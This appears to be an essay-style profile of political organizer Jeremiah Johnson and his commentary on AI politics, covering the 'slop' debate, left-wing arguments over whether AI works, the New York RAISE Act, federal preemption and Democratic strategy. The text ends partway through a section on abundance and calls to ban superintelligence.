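# Jeremiah Johnson on the politics of AI

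## Who Jeremiah Johnson is and the politics he argues from

Jeremiah Johnson is an American writer and political organizer. He co-founded the Center for New Liberalism (CNL), a group that works to keep the Democratic Party close to the center-left. He hosts its interview show, the New Liberal Podcast, and writes Infinite Scroll, a Substack newsletter about social media and its heaviest users. He is also a contributing writer at The Dispatch, an online political magazine.

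He studied statistics at the University of Georgia and worked as a data scientist in consumer research, but he is not an AI researcher. His commentary on AI grows out of his two usual subjects, how people argue online and what Democrats should stand for. In 2025 he complained in Infinite Scroll that people had started calling everything "slop", a word for low-quality content made in bulk, usually with AI. His podcast guests include Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the state's AI safety law, and Andy Masley, who writes about the energy and water that data centers use. His audience is small for political media but well placed. The podcast has passed a million downloads, and members of Congress speak at CNL's yearly summit in Washington.

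### From a Reddit forum to Washington

The group began almost as a prank on Reddit. In February 2017, according to the Wikipedia entry *Center for New Liberalism*, some users took over the forum r/neoliberal and turned it toward center-left politics. Johnson and Colin Mortimer, then a college student, met there as volunteer moderators. By then "neoliberal" was mostly an insult, the left's term for the free-market policies it blamed for inequality and climate change. Users adopted the name anyway and filled the forum with memes about trade policy and the Federal Reserve. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *The New Old Liberals* (2024), Johnson told Linda Kinstler that the name was ironic but that users also kind of meant it.

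In 2018 Johnson, Mortimer and a third moderator, Matthew Parlmer, combined the forum, a fast-growing Twitter account, a new podcast and the first local chapters into the Neoliberal Project. Volunteers ran it, and listener donations and sticker sales funded it. Two years later it joined the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI), a Washington think tank that supplied the Clinton administration with many of its ideas, and Johnson and Mortimer became the project's first full-time employees. The founders later dropped the "neoliberal" label. They told supporters in an email, Center for New Liberalism's *Our New Website and a New(ish) Name*, that they wanted to stop losing time to "arguments over nomenclature". Johnson said on a 2024 livestream that the old word was great for picking fights on the internet but much less useful for recruiting members of Congress.

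Since 2023 CNL has sat under New Democracy, PPI's sister organization, which lets it endorse candidates. PPI's executive director also runs New Democracy, and as of 2024 Johnson was on CNL's staff. He therefore advises Democrats on technology as a professional with a side in the party's internal fights. He told CJR that the most useful thing CNL can do is help Democrats win and keep them committed to liberalism rather than "some other ism". The group's influence is less clear. It counted over 80 chapters in 2022 and 62 in October 2025. When a member asked at a March 2024 meeting of the Washington chapter whether the chapter's endorsement might hurt a candidate, the chapter's head replied with a smile that it doesn't carry much weight.

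### New liberalism, populism and abundance

The Center for New Liberalism (CNL) calls its politics new liberalism. In *What We Believe*, the group argues that markets are "astonishingly good at creating wealth but less good at distributing that wealth", so it wants a capitalist economy with a strong safety net. It also wants looser zoning so that cities can build more homes, freer trade, much more immigration, a price on carbon and more nuclear power. It considers innovation the ultimate source of prosperity and wants policy to sustain it. In *The New Liberals' Mission to Reorient the Democratic Party*, a profile for The Dispatch, Grayson Logue describes a sticker that sums up these politics in nine core ideas, including "A tech-optimist society" and, last on the list, "Pragmatism over populism".

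Populism is politics that sets ordinary people against an elite. For Johnson and his colleagues, the typical example is an attack on large companies, especially technology companies. In *Democrats Need a Post-Populist Economics*, PPI's founder, Will Marshall, traced the mood to the 2008 financial crisis, which he argued left both the far left and the far right hostile to big business and, more recently, to Big Tech. Johnson used the word the same way in March 2023, after President Biden had asked Congress to pass the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill to stop the biggest platforms from favoring their own products. In *Joe Biden should stay above the populist anti-tech fray. This is why*, Johnson (2023) accused the bill's supporters in both parties of taking a "populist hammer" to American tech firms and attributed many of their reasons to political vendettas. Using the word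 this way conveys his opinion of a bill's supporters but little about the bill itself, since someone can favor an antitrust law without a grudge, after looking at how a platform treats its sellers.

Abundance, named after the 2025 book by Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, is the view that government should make it easier to build housing, energy and infrastructure. Logue points out that much of r/neoliberal held this view well before the book. Johnson interviewed Thompson in March 2025 and, when he reposted the conversation on the newsletter's own podcast, *Infinite Scroll*, called it one of his favorite episodes in a while. Some CNL members already extend the idea beyond housing and energy; the Denver New Liberals list "embracing technological innovation" as part of their abundance agenda. Johnson's own tone is less optimistic. When he wrote about the left's quarrel over the book in June 2025,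 he promised readers a trip "deeper into our grim AI future" in the newsletter issue's subtitle.

### Growth

Johnson defends economic growth most directly in *Economic Growth Is Good, Actually*, an October 2024 essay for The Bulwark. He argues briefly against degrowthers on the left, who want rich societies to produce and consume less. His main target is the "New Right", whose writers say that technocrats care about a line on a graph and ignore family, community and tradition.

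He first replies that the charge is false, because mainstream policy people constantly worry about birth rates, dying towns and deaths of despair. They watch GDP so closely, he argues, because it moves with nearly everything else people value, including life satisfaction, infant survival, safety from violence, leisure and freedom. He then argues that almost nobody leaves America or Europe to live in countries organized around tradition or faith, while many of those countries' own citizens leave for richer places. His main example is Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's government promised tradition and larger families, but young people kept moving to countries with better jobs.

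The migration argument is the better of the two because it rests on what people do when they have a choice. But it covers only those who move, and a higher wage can draw someone to a country whose way of life she likes less. The correlations are weaker support than they look, as Johnson's own example shows. He notes that some of the highest fertility rates in the United States belong to very high-income families, but a paragraph later he concedes that richer countries tend to have fewer children. Since the pattern reverses between the two comparisons, it can't settle whether more growth would raise fertility. Correlations like this are even further from showing that a particular source of growth, such as a new technology, will be good for the people whose work it displaces.

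The left can answer this style of argument without defending degrowth. The Sling's *The Hollowness of Growth as an Objective* (2025), which argues against Matthew Yglesias and other commentators close to Johnson's politics, says that modern progressives don't oppose growth but think it can't fix inequality alone. CNL also says that markets distribute wealth poorly, so the disagreement may be narrower than either side suggests. It is about how much redistribution should accompany growth, and whether to slow a profitable industry until that redistribution happens.

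A year earlier, Johnson (2023) had applied the premise to technology in *Europe's Tech Curbs Are a Double-Edged Sword*, an essay for Foreign Policy. He argued that Europe had nearly given up building technology companies and had turned to regulating American ones. By his count, 36 of the world's 50 largest tech firms were American and three were European. He treated AI as a new example of the same pattern. Britain was about to host a summit on AI safety, and its prime minister wanted to lead the world in governing AI, but few of the most important AI firms other than Google's DeepMind were in Britain. Johnson also reported, with evident sympathy, that business leaders feared the European Union's draft AI Act would cause an exodus of investment and that industry experts doubted it even defined AI properly.

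The essay is stronger on the gap between the continents than on its cause. Johnson cites the Collison brothers of Stripe, Jan Koum of WhatsApp and Sergey Brin of Google as talent that Europe lost. But Koum came from Ukraine and Brin from Moscow, both outside the EU, and all three companies were in business years before the EU's main privacy law took effect in 2018. Johnson acknowledges some of this problem when he describes a chicken-and-egg dynamic, in which Europe regulates harshly partly because it has no tech giants of its own to protect. He also grants that America's lighter regulation has had "disastrous results", citing Facebook's part in the genocide in Myanmar.

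Johnson doesn't oppose every rule. In February 2026, introducing an interview with Congressman Jake Auchincloss about a child-safety bill, he wrote that he had been skeptical of many past efforts to regulate in this area but was "increasingly skeptical of the idea that we should simply do nothing."

### Why online debate turns gloomy

Johnson's views on technology also draw on his belief that social media rewards extreme and pessimistic messages over accurate ones. He thinks this leaves people with a darker picture of the world than the facts support, as he explained at length in a 2026 conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk.

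Kevin O'Leary, a businessman and television personality, said it made him sick to see a young person earning $70,000 a year spend $28 on lunch. Some people online agreed that the young were wasteful, and others blamed a bad economy. Johnson pointed out that both sides assumed Generation Z (roughly, people born from the late 1990s to the early 2010s) is doing badly, and he said the data show the opposite. Gen Z owns homes at a significantly higher rate than millennials did at the same age, and it earns more than earlier generations did, even after inflation. Unemployment had stayed below 5 percent for five years. Johnson acknowledged, however, that the entry-level job market looked "a little grim".

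Johnson named no source for the income and housing figures. The comparison with millennials is also weak, because many of them reached their twenties around the 2008 crash, when few people that age were buying homes. Gen Z can do better than millennials did and still find houses painfully expensive.

He supported the wider claim with polls. He said consumer sentiment was at its lowest ever, lower than during the stagflation of the 1970s or the Great Recession, although unemployment was about 4.5 percent. In Gallup's long-running surveys, people said that race relations and the position of women had become worse since the 1990s. He recalled that when Gallup asked whether crime had risen over the past year, people said yes in "something like 29 out of the last 32 years", although crime has fallen a long way since the mid-1990s. He blamed the media system for this pessimism, and social media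 for a good part of it.

Mounk pointed out that if people have been wrong about crime for three decades, the error is older than social media. He suggested that people may just be gloomy about places they don't know. Many think crime is terrible nationally but fine on their own street, much as they despise Congress but like their own representative. Mounk also offered a rival explanation for the general mood. Living standards rose unusually fast in the middle of the twentieth century, he said, and people took that pace for normal, so ordinary growth now disappoints them.

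Johnson never really answered the point about crime. He agreed, citing the economist Robert Gordon, that growth may feel less dramatic than it did when it brought plumbing and antibiotics. He then turned to Martin Gurri's book *The Revolt of the Public*. In Johnson's telling, Gurri argues that elites have always failed to deliver on their promises, but the old media covered for them. When John F. Kennedy's Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba collapsed, the press mostly excused the failure by saying that the young president was learning. Social media exposes such failures as they happen and makes it easy to organize around them. Members of the resulting movements know what they oppose but seldom agree on what they want.

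This account explains why people distrust institutions much better than it explains why they think burglaries are up. An old human bias or the evening news could explain the crime polling at least as well as an algorithm could. Johnson is more convincing about recent changes, such as consumer sentiment falling below its level in past recessions, and Mounk agreed that the overall mood has darkened.

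Johnson says that many people will click on a video of a 400-pound cake but few on a video of a four-pound one, and he sees the same pattern in politics. A post saying that the world is burning and oligarchs are looting it will spread. A post saying that climate change is serious, that it will hurt some people and that good policy can limit the damage will get, in his estimate, "maybe seven total likes".

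Neither man mentions AI in the public transcript, but their discussion of climate extends easily to it, with two cautions. A claim that spreads because it is frightening can still be true. And the cake rule favors big claims, whether hopeful or frightening. It should help a boast that AI will cure every disease by 2030 as much as a prophecy of doom, so Johnson's theory, if taken seriously, is a reason to distrust both.

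Mounk also suggested that the most viral post may persuade nobody, since the people who fill their feeds with politics are a small and odd minority. He added that users learn to be skeptical. They once believed any ten-second clip of a stranger behaving badly, and now they ask what happened before the camera came on. Johnson thought this too hopeful unless the platforms change their algorithms. He put more faith in results, because people eventually notice when their lives improve, and in building communities where accuracy and good humor are the norm, which he compared to tending a garden.

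Johnson's own online community has always done some political fighting, and he understands how it works online partly because he is good at it. The early neoliberals won their following with pictures of central bankers shooting lasers from their eyes at populists, and in 2024 CJR quoted a post in which Johnson called left-wing critics of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez "incurable freaks".

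## His criticism of how the left talks about AI

On May 21, 2025, Johnson published an Infinite Scroll essay called "Stop Calling Everything Slop", subtitled "The degradation of a once-useful term". He complained that "slop" had once had a specific meaning and that people had spoiled the word by overusing it. Merriam-Webster later made "slop" its word of the year for 2025.

### What the word is for

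The programmer Simon Willison, whose blog helped to popularize the term "slop", uses it only for AI-generated content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed" (Willison, 2026). The definition doesn't depend on quality, so a dull chatbot summary that you asked for and checked isn't slop, but a fluent ten-page memo is if a manager sends it unread to forty colleagues who didn't want it. A complaint on Willison's blog describes people who find a real fault in some software and then have a chatbot rewrite their report. The new version is full of guessed causes and bogus steps for reproducing the fault, all stated with complete confidence.

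Few people use "slop" this strictly. Max Read's *What is "slop," exactly?* traces the online usage to the message board 4chan and ties it to AI only from early 2024. People have since turned the word into a suffix. Language Log's *Origins of slop* mentions 15 compounds ending in "slop" in Wiktionary and notes that "X-slop" can mean slop made by X, for X or about X. *In defense of slop*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists education slop, math slop, drug discovery slop and "urbanist slop". The last could mean bad writing by people who want denser cities, or bad writing meant to please them. Johnson's own movement campaigns for denser cities, so readers could use the label to dismiss him without saying what he got wrong.

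An essay in Scientific American, independent of Johnson's, argues that using "slop" more loosely makes the word less useful. Slop is now almost free to make, while it takes up other people's attention and makes them doubt what they see. Having a word for it helps people discourage it, but only if they don't also use the word for AI work that a person has guided with care, some of which museums have shown.

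One could reply that the loose sense of "slop" is the older one. If Read's history is right, the word had been linked with AI for little more than a year when Johnson wrote, so an appeal to its real meaning is weak. His case is stronger on usefulness, because someone who calls both a chatbot's bug report and a carefully made film "slop" has told you only that they dislike both. Johnson also kept using the word. His newsletter covered "YouTube's slop problems" five weeks after the essay and returned to YouTube slop in July.

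### "Ugh, Capitalism"

A year earlier, he had made a similar complaint about another all-purpose label, "capitalism". In *Ugh, Capitalism*, an essay for the magazine American Purpose subtitled "The laziest form of criticism on the internet", Johnson (2024) compared it to "The Man", the unseen power that disaffected characters blamed for everything in films and television from the 1970s to the 1990s. His model is Jack Black's speech in *School of Rock*, where Black plays a failure who blames The Man for the ozone layer, for Shamu the whale and for ruining rock music with MTV, and the audience laughs at him. Johnson thinks social commentators have become too savvy to rant about The Man, but now make the same vague complaint about capitalism in a more respectable form.

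The summary of *Ugh! Capitalism! with Jeremiah Johnson*, a podcast from the free-market think tank the Competitive Enterprise Institute, describes his targets as "extremely online people" who blame the market economy for everything in their lives. The examples he discussed there include bad architecture, loneliness, astrology and the color beige, according to the episode notes for the New Liberal Podcast's *Ugh, Capitalism*.

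The complaint about loneliness is harder to mock than the one about beige, and Johnson has made a version of it himself. In August 2025 he wrote that Mark Zuckerberg used to talk about building human connections, whereas Meta now designs its apps to maximize the time people spend scrolling short videos alone. That blames a company's pursuit of profit for loneliness, and it is a reasonable criticism because it identifies the company and explains how the harm comes about. By the same standard, "slop" is fair criticism when the critic can say who imposed what on whom. Johnson calls the person who rants about The Man a "disaffected loser", but that has no bearing on whether the person is right about, for example, the ozone layer.

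### His own complaints

Johnson is not a booster of AI, and he published several gloomy items in the spring and summer of 2025. On May 9 he wrote about "cooked students" ("cooked" is slang for doomed), though the headline didn't mention AI. In a June newsletter he promised a trip into "our grim AI future", and on June 28 he covered "serious developments in AI copyright law" alongside YouTube's slop. In September, after reading Chris Hayes's book *The Sirens' Call*, he reflected on how much of our lives "we unconsciously surrender to algorithms". The same month Pixel Envy (2025), a technology blog, quoted his theory of Meta, which sets aside the company's business results.

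His advice is less gloomy than his headlines. In an October 2025 step-by-step guide to introducing children to technology, he told parents to give them a tablet as early as age three or four. He seems to want people to learn to handle these tools early, with help, rather than avoid them.

### Does AI not work, or does it do harm?

People use "AI skepticism" to mean either that AI doesn't work as advertised or that it works and does harm. Plenty of people believe both claims, but a smarter model is evidence against the first and may well make the second more worrying.

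Johnson's essay on slop is about a word, so it doesn't refute either claim, but it does count against the common habit of moving from one to the other. In Willison's sense, calling something slop is an accusation of harm, that somebody used a machine to waste other people's time. People who call everything AI produces slop are implying that it can't produce anything good, and bad YouTube videos can't prove that, however many there are. Johnson's own worries are mostly about harm, and it would be odd to fear a grim AI future while thinking that AI is a fad.

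Other writers have been much more direct than Johnson in attacking the claim that AI doesn't work. The fullest attack is Dan Kagan-Kans's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026), in Transformer, a newsletter about AI. Kagan-Kans argues that left-wing intellectuals have settled on the view that a language model is just autocomplete, a program that guesses the next word and understands nothing. He quotes versions of this view from The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, and from the novelist Cory Doctorow, who calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine".

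Kagan-Kans traces the view to the linguist Emily Bender, who coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" with three co-authors in 2021. Bender holds that a system trained only on the form of language "cannot in principle" learn meaning. If that is true, no improvement in the models could count against it. Kagan-Kans says Bender understands this as a philosophical position, while many people who repeat it think they are describing what the software can do.

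He replies that "it only predicts the next word" describes a mechanism without showing how much it can achieve. He compares the claim to the old argument that carbon dioxide can't warm the planet because it makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere. He argues that a model probably has to build some representation of the world that the text describes to predict text well across millions of cases. Developers now also train models to give answers that people prefer and to work through problems in steps, so next-word prediction may no longer be a full description.

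Events since then have mostly supported Kagan-Kans. The New York Review of Books had written that chatbots "regurgitate and rearrange fragments" of existing text. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem in theoretical computer science. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, reported that the best public models succeed about half the time on some tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. People can still deny that such systems understand anything, but that doesn't settle whether programmers' jobs are safe.

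A narrower complaint, that AI is unreliable, has held up better. In Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, a furious reply to Kagan-Kans, Gita Jackson cites chatbots' tendency to miscount the Rs in "strawberry". Kelly and colleagues at Google tested this sort of failure in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), using 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. These results are a good reason to check a chatbot's work, but they can't support the view that the technology is fake.

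### Is the left absent or winning?

Kagan-Kans is less convincing when he moves from magazines to the left as a whole. His evidence is a handful of publications, some well-known critics and a viral post with more than 70,000 likes. He exempts The New Yorker and The New York Times, and he says that left-of-center politicians are doing better on AI than the intellectuals. Bernie Sanders is warning about AI, and Alex Bores, the New York legislator, told him that constituents worry about what AI can do rather than dismissing it. By the end, he is criticizing only a circle of writers, academics and Bluesky users.

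He also argues that left-wing critics contradict themselves when they say that bosses are replacing workers with AI and that AI can't do the work. He calls the resulting picture "practically Cubist". But both claims may be true, because a company can replace a good support agent with a bad chatbot if the chatbot is cheap enough and the customers have nowhere else to go.

He is right, though, that dismissing AI gets in the way of planning for it. People who think it is a con can only wait for the bubble to burst. In the fall of 2025, n+1 predicted that AI's improvement, "already slowing", would stall, but three much stronger models came out within weeks. Kagan-Kans also cites a survey in which 44 percent of Republican political consultants said they used AI for work every day, against 28 percent of Democratic ones. Not all of the right's use of AI is worth copying. The Bulwark's *The Slop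 Doctrine* describes how the right has adopted AI fakes as propaganda, including videos of James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, supposedly singing pro-trans show tunes.

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites, rejected the premise. In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* (2026), he pointed to polls in which Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, to local coalitions that have often stopped data centers, and to majority support for AI laws in New York, Colorado and California. The public also cheered the actors and screenwriters who struck in 2023, partly to stop studios from using AI against them. He credited much of this to left-liberal arguments about jobs, energy and training on artists' work without their consent. By June 2026 the writer Astra Taylor had made a similar case in The New Republic's *How Opposing Data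 Centers Can Save Democracy*, calling opposition to data centers a huge opportunity for Democrats.

Merchant and Kagan-Kans can both be right, because Merchant is looking at polls and laws while Kagan-Kans is judging how well magazines describe the technology. A movement can win votes with a poor understanding of how chatbots work. In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy called Merchant's rebuttal persuasive but still mostly sided with the left's critics.

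Merchant probably gives the left too much credit for the growing suspicion of AI. The Bulwark reports that suspicion is rising at roughly the same pace among Republicans and Democrats, which is hard to explain if left-wing arguments are the main cause. Merchant concedes that AI executives have contributed by announcing that they mean to automate the world's jobs. Michelle Goldberg (2025), in *Which party will lead the fight to rein in AI?*, found that a post by Matt Walsh, a right-wing pundit with whom she disagrees about almost everything else, summed up her own view of AI.

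None of the successes on Merchant's list depends on AI being autocomplete. Strikers can object to a studio replacing them without having a theory of meaning, and an artist whose work was used for training without permission has the same grievance whether or not the model understands pictures. Goldberg grants that AI has beneficial uses and may be better than people at spotting some cancers, but says it is ruining a long list of things. In Bateman and Merchant's *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), a podcast interview, Merchant describes AI as leverage that bosses use to deskill and destabilize workers. AI that works well would presumably give bosses more leverage. Neither Johnson's complaint about "slop" nor Kagan-Kans's attack on the autocomplete view addresses this kind of criticism.

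Jackson makes both kinds of argument in the Aftermath essay, insisting that language models are "just fancy pattern-matching machines" and that they mainly benefit the people selling them. The second argument would be stronger without the first. Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist, has a different objection to left-wing talk about AI. In The New York Times' *The left need sharper AI politics*, he asks how people who doubt that human nature exists can rank human agency above machine efficiency. But a critic can apply Jackson's test, which is whether AI improves a worker's life and livelihood, without settling what a human being is.

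The quarrel has also produced a lot of guessing about motives. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* cites Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who suggests that some on the left can't admit AI is world-changing because they need to believe the tech industry is vapid. Merchant wonders whether the people who call the left ignorant want to change the terms of a debate they are losing. Either guess could be true of particular people, but neither is evidence of whether AI works or whom it hurts.

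Among critics of AI, the technologist Anil Dash comes closest to Johnson's complaint. In a September 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Dash agreed with the substance of nearly every common critique of AI but said that competing to phrase them "in the most scathing way online" had done nothing to slow its adoption. Johnson's view that social media rewards the most extreme message would explain why critics keep doing it. It would also explain the strong wording of one of his own subtitles, which is about the laziest form of criticism on the internet.

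## What he tells Democrats about AI, and his views on risk and regulation

Johnson engaged most directly with AI regulation on April 30, 2026, when Alex Bores joined him on the New Liberal Podcast for 55 minutes. Bores, a New York assemblymember, had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on the most capable AI models, and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Most of Johnson's other advice to Democrats is about housing, taxes or older tech fights, so applying it to AI takes some inference.

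### The interview with Alex Bores

The Center for New Liberalism (CNL) said in its episode announcement, *Abundance and AI FT. Alex Bores*, that the show would cover how members of Congress from safely Democratic districts can get the most done, how Bores thinks about abundance and affordability, and why AI giants were attacking him so much. CNL blamed the attacks on "tech billionaires" who disliked his efforts to regulate AI. Three years earlier, Johnson had accused supporters of a tech antitrust bill of pursuing vendettas, so it is striking that his own show presented a tech regulator as the injured party. But CNL didn't say whether Johnson supports Bores's AI law, and inviting Bores onto the show doesn't establish that he does.

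The RAISE Act covers AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), starting January 1, 2027, they must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The tougher bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a company to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to drop the release ban, cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million and bring the text closer to California's existing law.

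The release ban was probably the part most likely to bother someone with Johnson's politics. In June 2026, on the Cato Institute podcast episode *The Abundance Alliance?*, he described abundance liberalism as a reaction against decades of government that cared more about checking boxes than building things. His example was a public toilet in San Francisco that cost a million dollars. The RAISE Act also creates paperwork, but a company can keep building while it files its reports, whereas a homebuilder waiting three years for a permit can't. By that standard, the signed law looks fairly harmless. But Johnson was talking about zoning and environmental review, and he never mentioned AI on the episode.

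Bores wants much more than the RAISE Act. His proposals for Congress, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz outlined in *AI #156 Part 2*, include age verification for risky AI services, mandatory scanning for signs of self-harm, clear guidelines for AI in schools, and new privacy laws. Johnson has been friendly to a related proposal from Congressman Jake Auchincloss, his guest in January 2026, who wants phones and computers to verify a user's age at the operating-system level so that each app doesn't have to. Johnson thought this bill was more nuanced than its rivals and less likely to backfire.

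Bores lost the Democratic primary. His platform had centered on AI in many ways, and it drew considerable support and substantial opposition from interest groups, according to an episode of the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* in which Bores looked back at the race (Frazier, Bores and Rozenshtein, 2026). Millions of dollars came into the race. The result isn't good evidence of how voters view AI regulation, since his rivals were also Democrats and voters had plenty of other reasons to prefer one of them. But other legislators will have noticed how much money a state AI law can bring into a race.

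### Policies that work and slogans that sell

Among Johnson's op-eds advising on technology or party strategy, the 2023 Foreign Policy essay on Europe deals directly with AI. His USA Today Network column from the same year was about an antitrust bill and urged President Biden to stay above populist attacks on tech. His two essays for The Dispatch, "Why Democrats Keep Losing: Policy—Not Messaging" (March 2025) and "Affordability Theater Is a Band-Aid, Not a Cure" (April 2026), have broader subjects. Both titles suggest that Democrats should worry less about how a policy sounds and more about whether it fixes the problem.

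His podcast took the same line ten days before the second essay. The guest was Ben Ritz, a budget expert, and the subject was a set of plans by Democratic senators to cut taxes sharply for the middle and upper middle class. In the listing at Play Podcasts' *The New Liberal Podcast*, the episode asks whether Democrats have a "slopulism" problem, and the summary says that the budget math doesn't work and that the approach is politically dangerous. ("Slopulism" is a blend of "slop" and "populism". Ten months earlier Johnson had asked people to stop calling everything slop.)

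Johnson would probably apply this to AI by calling it theater when a Democrat attacks AI companies because voters dislike them, with no idea what a law should require. A Democrat who can explain what a company must do and how the state will check is at least offering a policy. Johnson hasn't made this comparison, and it doesn't settle which AI laws are good, because a strict rule can be as well designed as a mild one.

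On the Cato Institute podcast, host Ryan Bourne cited a New York Times/Siena poll in which 94 percent of Democratic voters had either not heard of abundance or didn't know enough to have an opinion. Socialism was far better known and much better liked. Johnson replied that "messaging in politics matters quite a lot" and that an idea usually has to be simple to catch on, which he thought was partly why socialism was gaining. His reply is in some tension with the first Dispatch title.

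Both statements can be true, because a party needs a simple message to get voters to listen and visible results to keep them listening. Johnson compared Biden with Franklin Roosevelt, whose New Deal programs sometimes went from a bill in Congress to finished construction in under a year. Biden passed trillion-dollar bills, but in Johnson's view the money moved so slowly that voters saw almost no results, and no slogan could have made up for that. Moderates have a problem on AI because a 72-hour reporting deadline is harder to turn into a slogan than "ban superintelligence."

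Johnson prefers to win by persuading the people already in charge. He told Bourne that campaigns for looser zoning succeed because they convince officials, journalists and think tanks, and that nobody marches through New York or Dallas chanting about zoning. "We don't need the mass movement," he said. The approach works for zoning partly because most voters have never thought about zoning rules. Plenty of voters already have strong feelings about AI, and some of them march. An official whom CNL persuades to go easy on AI companies would have to worry about voters much more than one who changes a parking requirement.

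### Catastrophe, jobs and preemption

Johnson seems to have taken few, if any, public positions on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), or on AI's effect on employment. He told Mounk that the entry-level job market looked a little grim, but he didn't blame AI. Johnson also didn't mention extinction or models escaping control when he promoted his newsletter on Bluesky between April and October 2025.

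Johnson's general defense of growth bears only loosely on jobs. He told Bourne that people live better than they did 25 or 100 years ago mainly because the economy has grown, with new technology as part of the reason. That is a good argument against stopping a technology just because it destroys some jobs. But it assumes that AI will leave enough work that people do better than machines. Someone who doubts this can accept everything Johnson says about the past century and still worry about jobs.

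Johnson is open to restricting products that do harm. In the spring of 2025 he wrote an essay called "Should We Ban Gambling on Smartphones?" and followed it with an interview about what the government could do, so he was at least willing to consider banning a popular digital product. But the harm from gambling apps is familiar and its victims can be counted, while the worst fears about AI concern something that hasn't happened yet. A person can be strict about gambling apps and relaxed about those fears.

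The other gap is federal preemption, in which Congress overrides state laws. A broad version could void the RAISE Act. Johnson's record could support either side. He reported business leaders' fears of the EU's AI Act with sympathy, and fifty different state laws would give American companies a similar complaint. But on the Cato Institute podcast, he drew his evidence that abundance was working almost entirely from states, including New York's reform of its environmental review law and new housing rules in Minnesota and California. If he thinks blue states are finally governing well, he has some reason to let them try regulating AI.

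Democrats to Johnson's left have already chosen a side. While campaigning in the 2026 midterms, former Virginia congressman Tom Perriello compared preemption to NAFTA, the 1994 trade deal with Canada and Mexico that many workers blame for factory closures. In *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, Perriello (2026) wrote that what he heard on the trail suggested a deep divide between how the people and the powerful think about AI.

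The comparison is awkward for new liberals, who want freer trade and would mostly defend NAFTA on economic grounds, but they could still take it as a political warning. Leaders of both parties told workers that the deal would make the country richer, and the workers who lost out didn't forget. If AI makes the country richer in the same uneven way, candidates will find it very easy to campaign against a law that stops states from responding.

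### The case for running against AI

Many progressives think Johnson's caution about populism would lead Democrats to throw away a winning issue. Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, reported that Democratic strategists consider the backlash against Big Tech tailor-made for the party and that its leaders seem remarkably reluctant to use it. He wrote that large majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans want tougher rules for AI. Common Dreams' *Is AI the Final Populist Tipping Point?* (2026) blames the reluctance on money and asks whether Democrats will embrace an "AI-fueled economic populism" or keep giving in to rich donors.

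The reluctance is real, whatever its cause. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, Axios asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates whether they agreed with Senator Bernie Sanders that AI companies should stop building machines that people can't control. One answered directly, and about half didn't respond, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg. None embraced the idea, but almost nobody criticized Sanders either. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, called it a strategic error for Democrats not to claim the issue, and worried that JD Vance might do so first by backing a moratorium on data centers.

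The only critic was Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he asked, and called for faster permits and for tech companies to pay for upgrades to the energy system. That is close to what CNL would want a Democrat to say, but it mostly addresses electricity, while Sanders was asking about machines that people can't control.

Moderates haven't offered a better answer. Less than three months before the midterms, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* found that the party had a handful of one-off proposals, usually from its left flank, and no overall view of how to regulate models, use AI in schools or prepare for lost jobs. In May the reporter asked Senator Ed Markey to name something, "even just something small", that Democrats would do differently if they won Congress. Markey said they would hold hearings. The article lists antitrust among the subjects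 Democrats are now pretty unified on, which suggests that few of them took Johnson's 2023 advice.

There are two good reasons to doubt that AI is the winning issue progressives describe. Axios acknowledges that it isn't a top concern for most voters, except where they connect data centers with their electricity bills. And if Republican voters also want tougher rules, Republican candidates can promise them, as Carlson fears. If nearly everyone agrees on an issue, it will help the party that voters trust more, which may not be the party that talks about it more.

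Even so, the polls are a problem for Johnson's side of the party. Centrists usually tell Democrats to move toward the voters. In December 2025 Johnson interviewed Simon Bazelon, lead author of *Deciding to Win*, a report arguing that the party must moderate. That advice means moving away from the activists on immigration or crime, but if Winsor is right about the polling, it means supporting stricter regulation of AI, and a Democrat who opposes new rules is out of step with voters. Johnson can still say that a popular policy may be a bad one, as he would of the senators' tax cuts. But then he is asking Democrats to give up votes for good policy, and he owes them an explanation of what good AI policy is.

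### Abundance and superintelligence

On September 3, 2026, Sanders went further and announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. He also renewed his demand for a pause on advanced AI development. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

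Less than three weeks later, James Pethokoukis, an economics writer at the center-right American Enterprise Institute, complained that the same idea had spread to people who are supposed to like growth. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026), he considered calls for a ban inevitable and attributed them to an aversion across the political spectrum to the risk and disruption of technology-driven capitalism.

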